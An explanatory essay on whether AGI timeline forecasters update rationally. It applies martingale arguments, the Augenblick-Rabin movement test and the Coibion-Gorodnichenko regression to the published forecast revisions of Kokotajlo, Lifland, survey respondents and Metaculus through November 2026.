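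A forecaster can separate the response to new evidence from the correction of an old mistake by asking what they should have believed the day before the report came out. Suppose they had put 20% on AGI by 2032, but after rereading the public evidence they decide it should have been 35%. If the report has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, they should now go to 41%. Fifteen of the twenty-one points correct the mistake, and six are a response to the report. Conservation of expected evidence applies to those six. The forecaster can't use the other fifteen to predict what the next report will contain, but having missed some evidence is a reason to check for more.

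The report's own likelihood ratio is hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Infobae also reports METR's warnings that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

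When a forecaster's model gave a result less than a 4% chance, the forecaster also has to consider that the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues first did an ordinary Bayesian update, keeping their model and discarding every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. The median date for AI that could replace a company's human researchers became February 2027. But the remaining futures were the model's extreme cases, and they may have reached the right speedup for the wrong reasons. In many of them, AI was also improving faster than it had in reality, so the predicted dates moved later again when the forecasters also required a speedup of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

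## How much revision is compatible with rational belief

An outsider can seldom say how far one piece of news should have moved a forecast, because people disagree about how strong the news was. But conservation of expected evidence also limits how much a probability should move in total over all its revisions, and anyone can check published forecasts against that limit.

### How often p(doom) should change

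In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa argues that p(doom) should move by a percentage point more often than people expect. Suppose it starts at 50% and goes up or down by one point at a time, with equal probability, until it reaches 0% or 100%. This takes 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is almost five steps a week.

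The number comes from adding up variances. Whatever has happened so far, the expected next step of a martingale is zero, so its steps are uncorrelated, and the variance of the total change equals the sum of the variances of the steps. The total change here is 50 points up or 50 points down, which has a variance of 0.5², or 0.25. Each step has a variance of 0.01², or 0.0001. The expected number of steps is therefore

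0.25 / 0.0001 = 2,500

A walk that starts at p and moves in steps of size s takes an average of p(1 − p)/s² steps to reach 0 or 1. With steps of one percentage point, that is 1,600 steps from 20% and 99 from 1%. Because the number of steps is random, a full proof needs the optional stopping theorem.

Kwa doesn't think the real number is that high, since evidence comes in bursts and many people don't start at 50%. He would still expect an ideal market price for doom to move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

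Lawrence Chan, another AI safety researcher, objected that these averages can mislead. A forecaster who starts at 1% has a 50% chance of reaching zero on the first step, and a few very long walks pull the average up to 99. The average also depends heavily on the size of the steps, which the formula squares. With ten-point steps, a forecaster who starts at 50% needs only 25 steps on average.

In Chan's most extreme case, someone puts 50% on doom, spread evenly over the next ten years, and expects no warning signs before it happens. Their p(doom) then falls by about a tenth of a percentage point a week until doom happens or the decade ends. The only week with a change of more than a point is the one in which doom happens, so the expected number of such weeks is one half. The variances still add up to 0.25, but almost all of the total comes from a single jump.

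Chan was wary of this kind of reasoning in general. He recalled that the writer Nassim Taleb had started from a similar random walk and concluded that FiveThirtyEight's election forecasts were obviously wrong, partly because they did not stay near 50% until just before the vote.

After discussing it, the two agreed that some models imply a one-point change in most weeks and others don't. Changes of that size can still be frequent when a forecast also makes large jumps, as long as jumps of around ten points make up less than half of the total variance. If the other half is spread evenly over ten years, the weekly changes have a standard deviation of about 1.55 points, and slightly over half of them exceed one point if they are normally distributed. Kwa compared this to the S&P 500, which often moves 1% in a week but moves 10% only a couple of times a decade. They also agreed that Chan's case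 without warning signs almost never applies to a sufficiently smart forecaster.

They still differed over who should update this often. Kwa thinks AI produces enough news for many reasonable small updates. Chan was unsure that this holds for most people, but found it plausible for those who learn a lot about AI every week. Neither recommends aiming for a one-point change each week. They noted that superforecasters make many small updates, and that rounding these into larger, less frequent ones makes their forecasts on near-term questions worse. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) likewise found in *Small steps to accuracy* that people who update in small steps are better forecasters.

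The same formula can show that someone moves too much. One commenter's p(doom) was often shifting by five points within one to three weeks. The expected number of steps that size is about 100 over ten years. At one step every two weeks, the commenter would take 100 steps in less than four years. The commenter thought the shifts came mainly from reconsidering arguments, not from news. Carlsmith reports similar swings. On some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others the case for doom sounds suspiciously specific. Katja Grace suggested to him that people may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, an average over several days is probably a better forecast than any single day's number.

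### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), Augenblick and Rabin turn this arithmetic into a test that works for steps of any size. They define a forecast's movement as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty at any moment as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and falls to zero at 0 or 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so a person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be becoming more certain.

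The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast goes from p to q, its movement minus its reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows p, and the expected value of q is p by conservation of expected evidence, so the expected value of the right side is zero. This is true of every revision, and therefore of their sum. No uncertainty is left once a question resolves, so the expected movement over a forecast's whole life is p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. For a forecast that starts at 50%, this is 0.25, the figure Kwa used.

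Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the rule with someone who watches two fair coins land one after the other and forecasts whether both will be heads.

| Result | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four results are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16. The initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, which is also 3/16. The rule holds only on average, and no single result here has a movement of 3/16.

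Squaring the changes gives large jumps more weight. A rise of ten percentage points has a movement of 0.01 if it happens at once, but only 0.001 if it happens in ten equal steps. Without squaring, there would be no limit to test, because the changes in a rational forecast can add up to any total if it moves back and forth in tiny steps.

### Testing one forecaster

Suppose someone's probability of AGI by 2030 goes from 20% to 35%, 50%, 35% and then 55%. Three changes of fifteen points and one of twenty give a movement of 3 × 0.0225 + 0.04, or 0.1075. The uncertainty rises from 0.16 to 0.2475, so the reduction is −0.0875. The excess movement is 0.1075 − (−0.0875), or 0.195.

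This is only weak evidence of bias, because a rational forecaster's excess is zero only when averaged over everything that could have happened. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% will sometimes get news that moves them towards 50%. The first rise, from 20% to 35%, adds 0.09 to the excess, while a drop to 5% would have subtracted 0.09.

Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement would be hard to reconcile with rational updating. Movement can't be negative, and its expected value under rational updating is p(1 − p), so the chance that it reaches twenty times that value is at most 5%. For a forecast that starts at 20%, the threshold is 3.2. A tighter version of the argument lowers it to about 2.2, which is still twenty times the movement in the example. These thresholds are cautious because they allow for the worst possible pattern of news. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the tighter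 version gives 2.69, but Augenblick and Rabin think the true figure is closer to 1.31.

A single series of forecasts can't show that beliefs move too little, either. They give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If his chance of winning starts at 50% and rises to 100% in a hundred steps of half a point, the total movement is 0.0025, a hundredth of the expected 0.25. Yet half of such politicians win, so a rational observer will see this little movement half the time. This is an extreme case of the skewed news that Lewis uses to defend steady drift.

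A useful test therefore has to combine many series. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a minimum total movement of 3, which would take 28 series like the invented one. Forecasts by 28 people about AGI by 2030 still wouldn't be enough, because they all concern the same event and respond to much the same news.

Some other weaknesses in published forecasts matter less than one might expect. If someone publishes once a year, the test treats several updates as one larger update, and the rule still holds. The rule is harder to apply when people choose when to publish, because they may publish only after dramatic news. It then holds for the whole series only if the series includes the final answer, so a complete test of forecasts of AGI by 2030 may have to wait until 2030. Random errors in reported probabilities add only a little excess movement. In one simulation, errors of up to about five percentage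 points either way around a forecast of 50% raised movement by 2%. Rounding to the nearest 10% raised it by 9%, though the effect of rounding varied from case to case.

### What the test finds in practice

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to almost 600,000 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made between 2011 and 2014 about 291 geopolitical events. They added the final outcome to each series of forecasts. Movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by about 20%, and 64% of the forecasters had positive excess movement.

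Sloppy reporting is unlikely to explain the whole excess, because it would require random errors with a standard deviation of thirteen percentage points when a forecaster's true belief was near 50%. Some people also seem consistently more prone to excess movement. Among those who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. The organizers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, which may have made some of them less careful.

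Excess movement can come from giving new evidence too much weight or from forgetting old evidence. In the simulations, someone who gave each signal 25% too much weight in log-odds moved 27% too much, and someone who gave it 25% too little moved 27% too little. Forgetting had a much larger effect, and a person who discounted their existing log-odds by a quarter at every update moved almost two and a half times as much as they should have. An excess of 20% could therefore come from quite mild forgetting.

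Betting markets came closer to the rule. Prices on sports matches at the British exchange Betfair moved 4.6% too much, but only 1.2% too much after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. An algorithm's estimates of each baseball team's chance of winning during a game moved about 7% too little.

Whether people over-react or under-react also seems to depend on the strength of the evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that market prices moved too much when signals were weak and too little when they were strong. Much of the news about AI is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, so if the same pattern holds, forecasters are more likely to over-react to it than to under-react. But they may also get a few strong signals, such as the first clear evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, and react too little to those.

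### Why a list of dates is harder to judge

Many people publish dates instead of probabilities, and the test is much weaker for dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, for any sequence of expected values, some Bayesian with suitable beliefs would be almost certain to produce it.

Suppose a forecaster's mean date for AGI goes from 2050 to 2045, 2040, 2035 and 2030. Before each revision, they gave a 99% chance to news that would make the mean five years earlier and a 1% chance to news that would make it 495 years later, perhaps a proof that every known approach to AI is a dead end. The expected change each time is zero (0.99 × 5 = 0.01 × 495), and the chance of all four shortenings is about 96%. A rarer and larger possible delay can balance shortenings of any size in the same way. Mean dates that only get earlier therefore don't by themselves show that a forecaster is irrational.

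Moves to later dates are more tightly limited, because the theorem in its full form requires outcomes that can be extreme in both directions, and AGI can't arrive before today. Measured from the start of 2027, a mean of 2040 is thirteen years away and a mean of 2050 is twenty-three. If the mean is now 2040, the chance that it later reaches 2050 can't exceed 13/23, or 57%, since the mean can never be less than zero years away. A forecaster whose mean kept falling to 2040 and returning to 2050 would eventually look suspicious, because the chance of ten such returns is at most 0.3%.

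Shortenings also become testable if the forecaster publishes the spread of their distribution. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected movement of the mean equals the expected reduction in the distribution's variance. The forecaster with the 1% chance of terrible news must have started with a standard deviation of almost a hundred years. If they had published a standard deviation of ten years, they could not have used that excuse, and the chance of their mean ever moving twenty years earlier would have been at most 20%.

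A probability p for a fixed year doesn't have this problem, because p alone determines the variance, p(1 − p). Even the rule about variance fails for medians.

### Drift towards one answer

The main complaint about AI forecasts is that they keep moving in the same direction, and the movement test is poorly suited to detecting this. Suppose someone's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 20% to 35%, 50%, 65%, 80% and 95%. The five changes of fifteen points give a movement of 0.1125. Uncertainty falls from 0.16 to 0.0475, a reduction of 0.1125. The excess is zero, so the test detects no bias despite five consecutive increases.

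This happens because the formula (2p − 1)(p − q) is positive when a forecast moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. The first two rises in the example count as excess movement, and the last two cancel them. The middle rise starts at exactly 50%, where the formula gives zero for any move, so the test can't detect an error in it.

A simpler test is better for detecting drift. The average change in a Bayesian's probabilities should be zero, so a researcher can average the changes across many forecasts and check whether the result differs from zero by more than chance would allow. Augenblick and Rabin note that using this test to look for a bias towards one outcome requires knowing which outcome that is. For AI, the critics have already named the outcome, so a researcher only has to word every question so that a higher probability means earlier arrival.

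They compared the two tests in simulations. When forecasters began at 60% instead of the correct 50%, the simple test detected the error 52% of the time in sets of 100 series, and the movement test 6%, barely above its false-alarm rate. When forecasters instead gave each signal 20% too much weight, the movement test detected the error 62% of the time and the simple test 3%. Nordhaus's test for correlated revisions is the natural choice for detecting partial adjustment.

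Drift is still hard to detect in short records. Starting at 20%, the forecast of the biased reader described earlier, who gives contrary signals half their proper weight, should rise by about 1.5 points per signal on average. But each signal moves the forecast up seven points or down three, and this variation hides the drift. If the updates stayed that size, a researcher would need about 45 of them for an even chance of detecting the bias. Few people have published that many probabilities for the same AI question.

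### Very low and very high estimates

Another rule can expose an extreme forecast using only two numbers. Carlsmith points out that a person should never assign more than a 1/x chance to their probability ever growing x-fold. For example, they should assign at most a 50% chance to their probability ever doubling and at most a 10% chance to it ever growing tenfold.

To prove this, write p for today's probability and A for the event that it ever reaches xp. Imagine that the forecaster stops updating the first time this happens. The average of their possible final forecasts must be p. The cases where A happens contribute at least P(A) × xp to that average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So

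p ≥ P(A) × xp

and dividing by xp gives P(A) ≤ 1/x. The rule covers the highest point the forecast ever reaches, even if it falls again afterwards.

The limit matters most for very small probabilities. Carlsmith applies it to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk of doom at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Thorstad later called that number too generous, and he doubts that anyone can estimate the risk sensibly. Someone who holds the one-in-five-million estimate must think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that they will ever reach 0.2%, and at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that they will ever reach 1%. If they thought GPT-6 would more likely than not be at least as good as it turns out to be, then seeing it can at most double their estimate, to 0.00004%. If seeing GPT-6 makes them feel that 1% is about right, the evidence can't justify the change, and their old number was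 probably wrong.

People who are waiting for a particular sign can check their estimates in the same way. Carlsmith imagines someone who puts the probability of doom below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for it. If they think there is a 10% chance that such a paper will appear within a few years, and it would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above 0.1%.

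The rule also applies to people who are almost certain of doom, because their probability of survival is very small. Someone who puts 99.99% on doom gives survival a 0.01% chance. For their probability of doom to fall to 99%, that chance would have to grow a hundredfold, so they must be at least 99% sure that they will never become even that hopeful. Similarly, a forecaster who puts 95% on AGI by 2035 should give at most a 10% chance that their forecast will ever drop to 50%.

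Ordinary timelines forecasts leave much more room for revision. In 2021 Lifland gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance by 2036. By 2025 his median for AGI was 2031, so he gave AGI more than a 50% chance by 2036. If we treat the two milestones as the same, the chance of such a rise, given his 2021 forecast, was at most slightly more than one in five. The rise is surprising, but it doesn't show that he was irrational in 2021.

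Even a clear violation does not make the new number wrong. Carlsmith thinks extreme probabilities often have no careful distribution behind them. He imagines someone who, when pressed, puts the chance of the next US president being a potato at one in 10^50, then a moment later prefers one in 10^40. Their estimate has grown ten-billion-fold without any new evidence, but only because they never had a precise belief. He advises them to say "oops". The same advice applies to someone who once put the probability of doom at 0.00002% and now finds 20% more reasonable, though they should first check whether they have forgotten something they knew when they made the earlier estimate.

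## The record of revised forecasts

Lifland's run of five revisions to earlier dates ended in April 2025. He and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts later during the rest of that year, then earlier again in 2026. Their records are unusually detailed because the AI Futures Project has published their median forecasts for AGI going back to 2018, with whatever reasons they gave at the time or could remember.

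### Kokotajlo and Lifland

The two tables extend the published list to November 2026 and leave out forecasts that repeated the previous date. Since January 2026 the project has used "AGI" to mean top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of each table concerns an earlier milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company would rather rely on this AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

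Kokotajlo's record begins with two medians that Lifland inferred from probabilities.

| Date of forecast | Median | Milestone | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (inferred) | Human-level machine intelligence | None recorded |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred) | Human-level machine intelligence | None recorded |
| November 2020 | 2030 | "Point of no return" | None recorded |
| August 2021 | 2029 | AGI | None recorded |
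| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI | None, but he had joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI | An argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI | A conversation with another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | AGI | Slower progress than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | AGI | None recorded |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | AGI | Faster progress in AI programming |
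| November 2026 | 2027, previously end of 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

Lifland gave more reasons.

| Date of forecast | Median | Milestone | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Transformative AI | Distrust of short timelines among people in AI safety |
| July 2022 | 2050 | AGI | Surprising scores on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | AGI | Forgotten, but probably GPT-4 and similar progress |
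| Mid-2024 | 2035 | AGI | Time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | AGI | Early output of a new model, and another surprising benchmark |
| April 2025 | 2031 | AGI | Output of the finished model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | AGI | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | AGI | Early output of a replacement model |
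| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | AGI | Faster progress in AI programming |
| November 2026 | 2027, previously about 2030 | Superhuman AI researcher | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

In 2021, Lifland thought that people who go into AI safety are biased towards short timelines or selected for them, so he made his first forecast later to correct for this. Judging by his more recent forecasts, this correction was far too large.

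### Cotra, the surveys and Metaculus

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040 and gave a 35% chance by 2036. She attributed the change partly to a less demanding picture of what such an AI would need to do. In November 2023 she expected AI to be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs in about 2036, while Kokotajlo expected this in 2027.

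AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The median for the automation of every occupation moved from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023. The 2023 medians for the two milestones were therefore 69 years apart, about five times the 13 years by which a year of news seems to have moved the first. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points out that the answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year by which it would reach a given probability.

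The 2023 survey also invited researchers from more conferences than the previous one, so some of the thirteen-year revision may reflect a change in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem in 2023 by following the same 22 people for eight weeks, but it measured revisions to the risk of catastrophe, which provide little evidence about dates.

People on Metaculus can join a question or stop updating their forecasts whenever they like, so the community's median can move even if no individual changes their mind. The site also has more than one AGI question. In 2020 Lifland forecast 2041 for the question about "weakly general AI", though he probably expected AGI itself later. At the end of 2025, an aggregate of forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%.

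### People who have forecast more than once

A chart posted on LessWrong in April 2026 tracks how individuals revised their AGI forecasts. It includes people who had made at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of their uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their forecasts earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier, including the chart's author.

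The author warns that people define AGI differently, and that some changed their definition between forecasts. The chart combines forecasts of a "superhuman coder" with forecasts of AI that can do 99% of remote work, which the author calls very debatable. The author also had to guess many of the 80% confidence intervals, and rounded the date when each forecast was made to one of four: 2023 or earlier, early 2025, late 2025 or April 2026. With four dates, the chart can show at most three revisions per person, and it omits any change that was reversed before the next date.

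The author thinks other people's revisions suggest how one's own forecast may soon move, and treats this as a reason to move it now. At the end of 2025, the same reasoning would have been a reason to choose a later date, just before everyone on the chart who revised their forecast moved it earlier.

### New results, corrected models and changed questions

New results justify a revised forecast most convincingly when forecasters explain what they had expected instead. In July 2022 Lifland wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on MATH and MMLU, which test competition mathematics and academic knowledge. The Redwood Research forecaster who roughly doubled their estimate of the probability of automated AI research by the end of 2028 was more exact. This forecaster had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on certain easily checked programming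 tasks as on METR's tasks, but it was about twenty times as long. Lifland's largest revision, from 2050 to 2038, is much harder to assess because he no longer remembers exactly why he made it.

The reason a forecaster gives for a revision may also differ from its cause. In February 2025 Kokotajlo said he had moved his forecast later because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. He added that he probably found it convincing because of a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. His revision was therefore at least partly a response to news.

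Much of the 2025 shift to later dates came from corrections to models. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the *AI 2027* scenario. A large part of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before that point. The project could have made this correction even if every new AI system had performed as expected. Kokotajlo also said in November 2025 that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July.

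In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward two forecasts for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought that time horizons were doubling faster, partly because of new AI systems and partly because METR had remeasured old ones.

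Only Kokotajlo also changed the requirement for an automated coder. He had required it to manage three-year tasks at an 80% success rate, but lowered this to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This threefold reduction removes about 1.6 doublings in task length. At four months per doubling, it accounts for about six months of the change in his forecast, or less if the doublings get shorter over time. He used Opus 4.6 twice, as a point on the trend and as a reason to lower the requirement. One system can be evidence for both, but he would have to be careful not to count the same strength twice.

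By August the AI Futures Project preferred a different method, based on the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put this factor at 2 and thought it would be 20 for an automated coder. The method assumes that the factor minus one grows exponentially. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at his estimate of five months per doubling. That gives May 2028, which is consistent with his April median of mid-2028.

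The project admitted that it might have subconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed its existing views. Lifland had looked at the results of a simple version of the method before choosing his numbers. This kind of bias would keep a forecast close to its earlier value, so it could cause under-reaction but not steady drift.

The same update fixed an approximation that had made predicted dates too early, and it changed the question by assuming no slowdown. The overall forecasts moved slightly earlier, but changing the question could have caused that on its own. Cotra's less demanding picture of transformative AI creates the same difficulty, because a forecaster who adopts a less demanding definition will predict an earlier date even if their view of AI progress stays the same.

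In November, forecasts changed mainly because of a new result. Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations of the recent evidence, which gave dates for the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They all now expect it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He thinks the update was overdue but worries that some people have now gone too far. Naam rejects the shorter dates because of the companies' figures on real work.

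### Counting the signs

If we ignore the sizes of Lifland's revisions and the reasons for them, we can ask how often chance alone would produce their directions. His table contains nine revisions and leaves out two smaller changes whose direction is doubtful. One was in January 2026, when he changed "2035" to "January 2035". The AI Futures Project reads "2035" as the middle of the year, so he may only have become more precise. The other was in August, when the question changed.

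Seven of the nine revisions are towards earlier dates. If each direction were a coin flip, the chance of at least seven would be

(36 + 9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 46/512, or about 9%

The numbers on the left count the ways to get seven, eight and nine moves to earlier dates. This is weak evidence that the moves don't behave like coin flips, which are a poor standard for medians anyway.

The run of five also looks less striking among all nine revisions. If each revision is equally likely to move the date earlier or later, five given revisions have a 3% chance of all moving it earlier, but a run of five could start at any of the first five revisions. Of the 512 possible sequences, 16 have such a run starting at the first revision, and 8 have one starting at each of the next four. The chance of a run of at least five is therefore 48/512, or about 9.4%. If five moves to later dates would have been just as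 striking, the chance doubles to about 19%.

Kokotajlo's ten revisions are more evenly divided, with six towards earlier dates and four towards later ones. But they fall into only three blocks: four earlier, four later, then two earlier. A random shuffle would produce three blocks or fewer only 5% of the time (10 of the 210 possible orders). This could be a sign of partial adjustment, in which one revision predicts the next.

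However, the result depends on how often he stated a date. Between August 2025 and January 2026 he went from 2028 to "EOY 2029", then "around 2030" and then December 2030. If he had said nothing between April 2025 and January 2026, we would count these three moves as one, even though his view of AI would have followed the same path. The pattern would then be four moves earlier, then two later, then two earlier, and the chance of three blocks or fewer would rise to 29%.

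The direction of a small revision may not be meaningful. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked closely at their numbers and decided their views were close to Lifland's. They described this as an update towards slightly longer timelines, and said their views were not very stable on reflection.

### Why more forecasters add little

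Forecasters' revisions are not independent when they respond to the same evidence, so combining them into one large sample can make a shared direction look more significant than it is. Suppose ten forecasters are each equally likely to revise earlier or later. The chance that all ten revise earlier is 1 in 1,024 if they revise independently, but 1 in 2 if they all react the same way to one report. METR's report on Anthropic came close to the second case in November 2026, when it moved several prominent forecasters at once.

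Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size. If n forecasters' revisions all have a correlation of r with one another, their average is as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent revisions. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters count for 1.8 and a hundred count for just under 2. Adding still more can never raise the number above 1/r, which here is 2. Nobody has measured the correlation between AI forecasters, but 0.5 does not seem high for people who work on the same model and read the same reports.

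The same news can move forecasters in different directions. In a LessWrong discussion of whether time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every seven, one forecaster thought Kokotajlo should become slightly less confident of AGI by 2027, because he had given it a 50% chance. The forecaster had given it 20% to 25% and planned to stay there. Someone at 10% or less should probably move up. So when nearly everyone moves the same way, as on the LessWrong chart in early 2026, they probably started with similar assumptions.

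Forecasters also copy each other, sometimes openly and for good reasons. When Kokotajlo chose five months as the doubling time in August 2026, he was partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction, implied about three and a half months, which would have moved the result of the simple calculation from May 2028 to about November 2027. Kokotajlo's February 2025 revision came from Lifland's argument, and his August 2025 revision followed a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland attributes one of his own revisions partly to the people he was spending time with. Treating their revisions as independent would count some of the same judgments two or three times.

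The choice of whom to study also matters. Suppose 22 forecasters each revise their forecasts five times, and each revision is equally likely to be earlier or later. There is a 50% chance that at least one of them will move their forecast earlier all five times. If journalists and critics then write about that person, the record will look far less likely than it was. Kokotajlo and Lifland are famous mainly for *AI 2027*, a scenario that attracted attention because its date was so early. Few people have compiled the revisions of forecasters who still expect AGI in 2080.

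Finally, part of the record is reconstructed. Kokotajlo's first revision is the difference between two inferred medians, and his second is the difference between an inferred median for human-level AI and a stated one for a "point of no return". Without these two revisions, which are his largest, he moved to earlier dates twice before 2025 instead of four times, and the rest of his record contains as many moves to later dates as to earlier ones.

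### Whether the reversals fit a downward bias

A constant bias could mean that a forecaster's date is always too early by the same number of years. Revisions can't reveal this bias, because the error cancels when we subtract one forecast from the other. If the evidence justifies 2040 and later 2045, a forecaster who says 2035 and then 2040 has correctly moved the date five years later. The reversals of 2025 therefore can't rule out that the whole group expects AGI too soon. Only AGI's arrival date or forecasts of nearer events could test that.

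Critics more often allege a bias that pulls the date earlier at every revision. The reversals count against a strong version of this. The reader in the earlier example, who gave contrary signals half their proper weight, had a 25% chance of moving later at each revision, and so would move later twice in a row about 6% of the time. Lifland moved later twice in 2025, and Kokotajlo did so four times between February 2025 and January 2026, ending up three and a half years later. If each of Kokotajlo's four revisions had included a pull of one year towards an earlier date, the evidence would have had to justify a move of about seven and a half years. That is possible, but nobody has argued that the news of 2025 justified so large a move.

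A weaker bias fits the record better, and the record doesn't rule it out. Critics could also say that the bias varies, for example because people become more afraid when AI is in the news. They would then need to measure fear independently of the forecasts, because otherwise their theory could explain a revision in either direction.

The reversals are also hard to explain with the simplest account of under-reaction, in which a forecaster closes only part of the gap between their forecast and the date the evidence justifies, and so never moves past that date. If Lifland's forecast of 2031 was still later than the evidence justified, his next forecast should have been earlier. When he moved to 2033, either the justified date had become later than his own or he was responding to something else, such as a corrected model. In April 2025, advice to "update all the way" would have made his forecast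 earlier just before he moved it later by four years. By November 2026 he had moved it so much earlier that the same advice looked good again, at least if his latest forecast is right.

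## Evidence on whether forecasters move too much or too little

Forecasters can repeatedly move their AGI dates earlier because they react too little to each piece of news, or because they give too much weight to signs of early arrival and too little to contrary evidence. In the first case, AGI will tend to arrive before their current date, and in the second, after it. Nobody can check this for AGI yet, but researchers have compared many thousands of other forecasts with what happened, and some forecasts about AI can now be checked too.

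### Errors that revisions predict

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed a simple test. For each event, a researcher takes the latest revision of the forecast and the error that remained after it, then fits a line through the results:

outcome − forecast = constant + slope × revision

If forecasters make full use of the news, their revisions don't predict their remaining errors, and the slope is zero. A positive slope means that they under-reacted and should have revised their forecasts further in the same direction. A negative slope means that they over-reacted.

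Suppose four people predict what an AI system will score on a test at the end of the year, and all start at 50. News then arrives that justifies a forecast of either 70 or 30, with equal probability. On average, the final score equals the justified forecast.

| How the forecaster reacts | After news of fast progress: revision / error | After news of slow progress: revision / error | Average error | Slope |
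|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all news half its weight | +10 / +10 | −10 / −10 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives all news one and a half times its weight | +30 / −10 | −30 / +10 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Halves the weight of slow news only | +20 / 0 | −10 / −10 | −5 | 0.33 |
| Exaggerates fast news only | +30 / −10 | −20 / 0 | −5 | −0.2 |

The last two forecasters both favor evidence of fast progress, as critics say worried people do, but their slopes have opposite signs. Someone who looked only at the slope would conclude that the third forecaster under-reacts and should update further, even though that forecaster's forecasts are already too high on average. To detect asymmetric updating, a researcher has to check the average error as well, or compare the errors after upward revisions with those after downward revisions.

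Coibion and Gorodnichenko derived the slope from a model in which only some forecasters look at the news in each period. If a fraction k of them move all the way to the justified forecast and the rest don't move, the average forecast closes a fraction k of the gap, and the slope is

(1 − k) / k

With k = 0.3 this is about 2.3. In the earlier model of partial adjustment, the revisions still to come also add up to about 2.3 times the latest revision.

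For professional forecasts of US inflation from 1969 to 2010, the slope was 1.23 (standard error 0.50). That implies a k of about 0.45, as if each forecaster caught up with the news every six or seven months. Pooled forecasts of five economic variables in twelve industrialized countries gave almost the same slope.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko point out that fully informed forecasters who dislike changing their forecasts, for fear of harming their reputations, would also produce a positive slope, so the slope alone isn't enough to determine why forecasts lag. They doubt that reputation explains their results, because they found similar ones for consumers and for the inflation expectations implied by financial markets. Reputation is harder to rule out for AI forecasters, who publish under their own names and often have a well-known date to defend.

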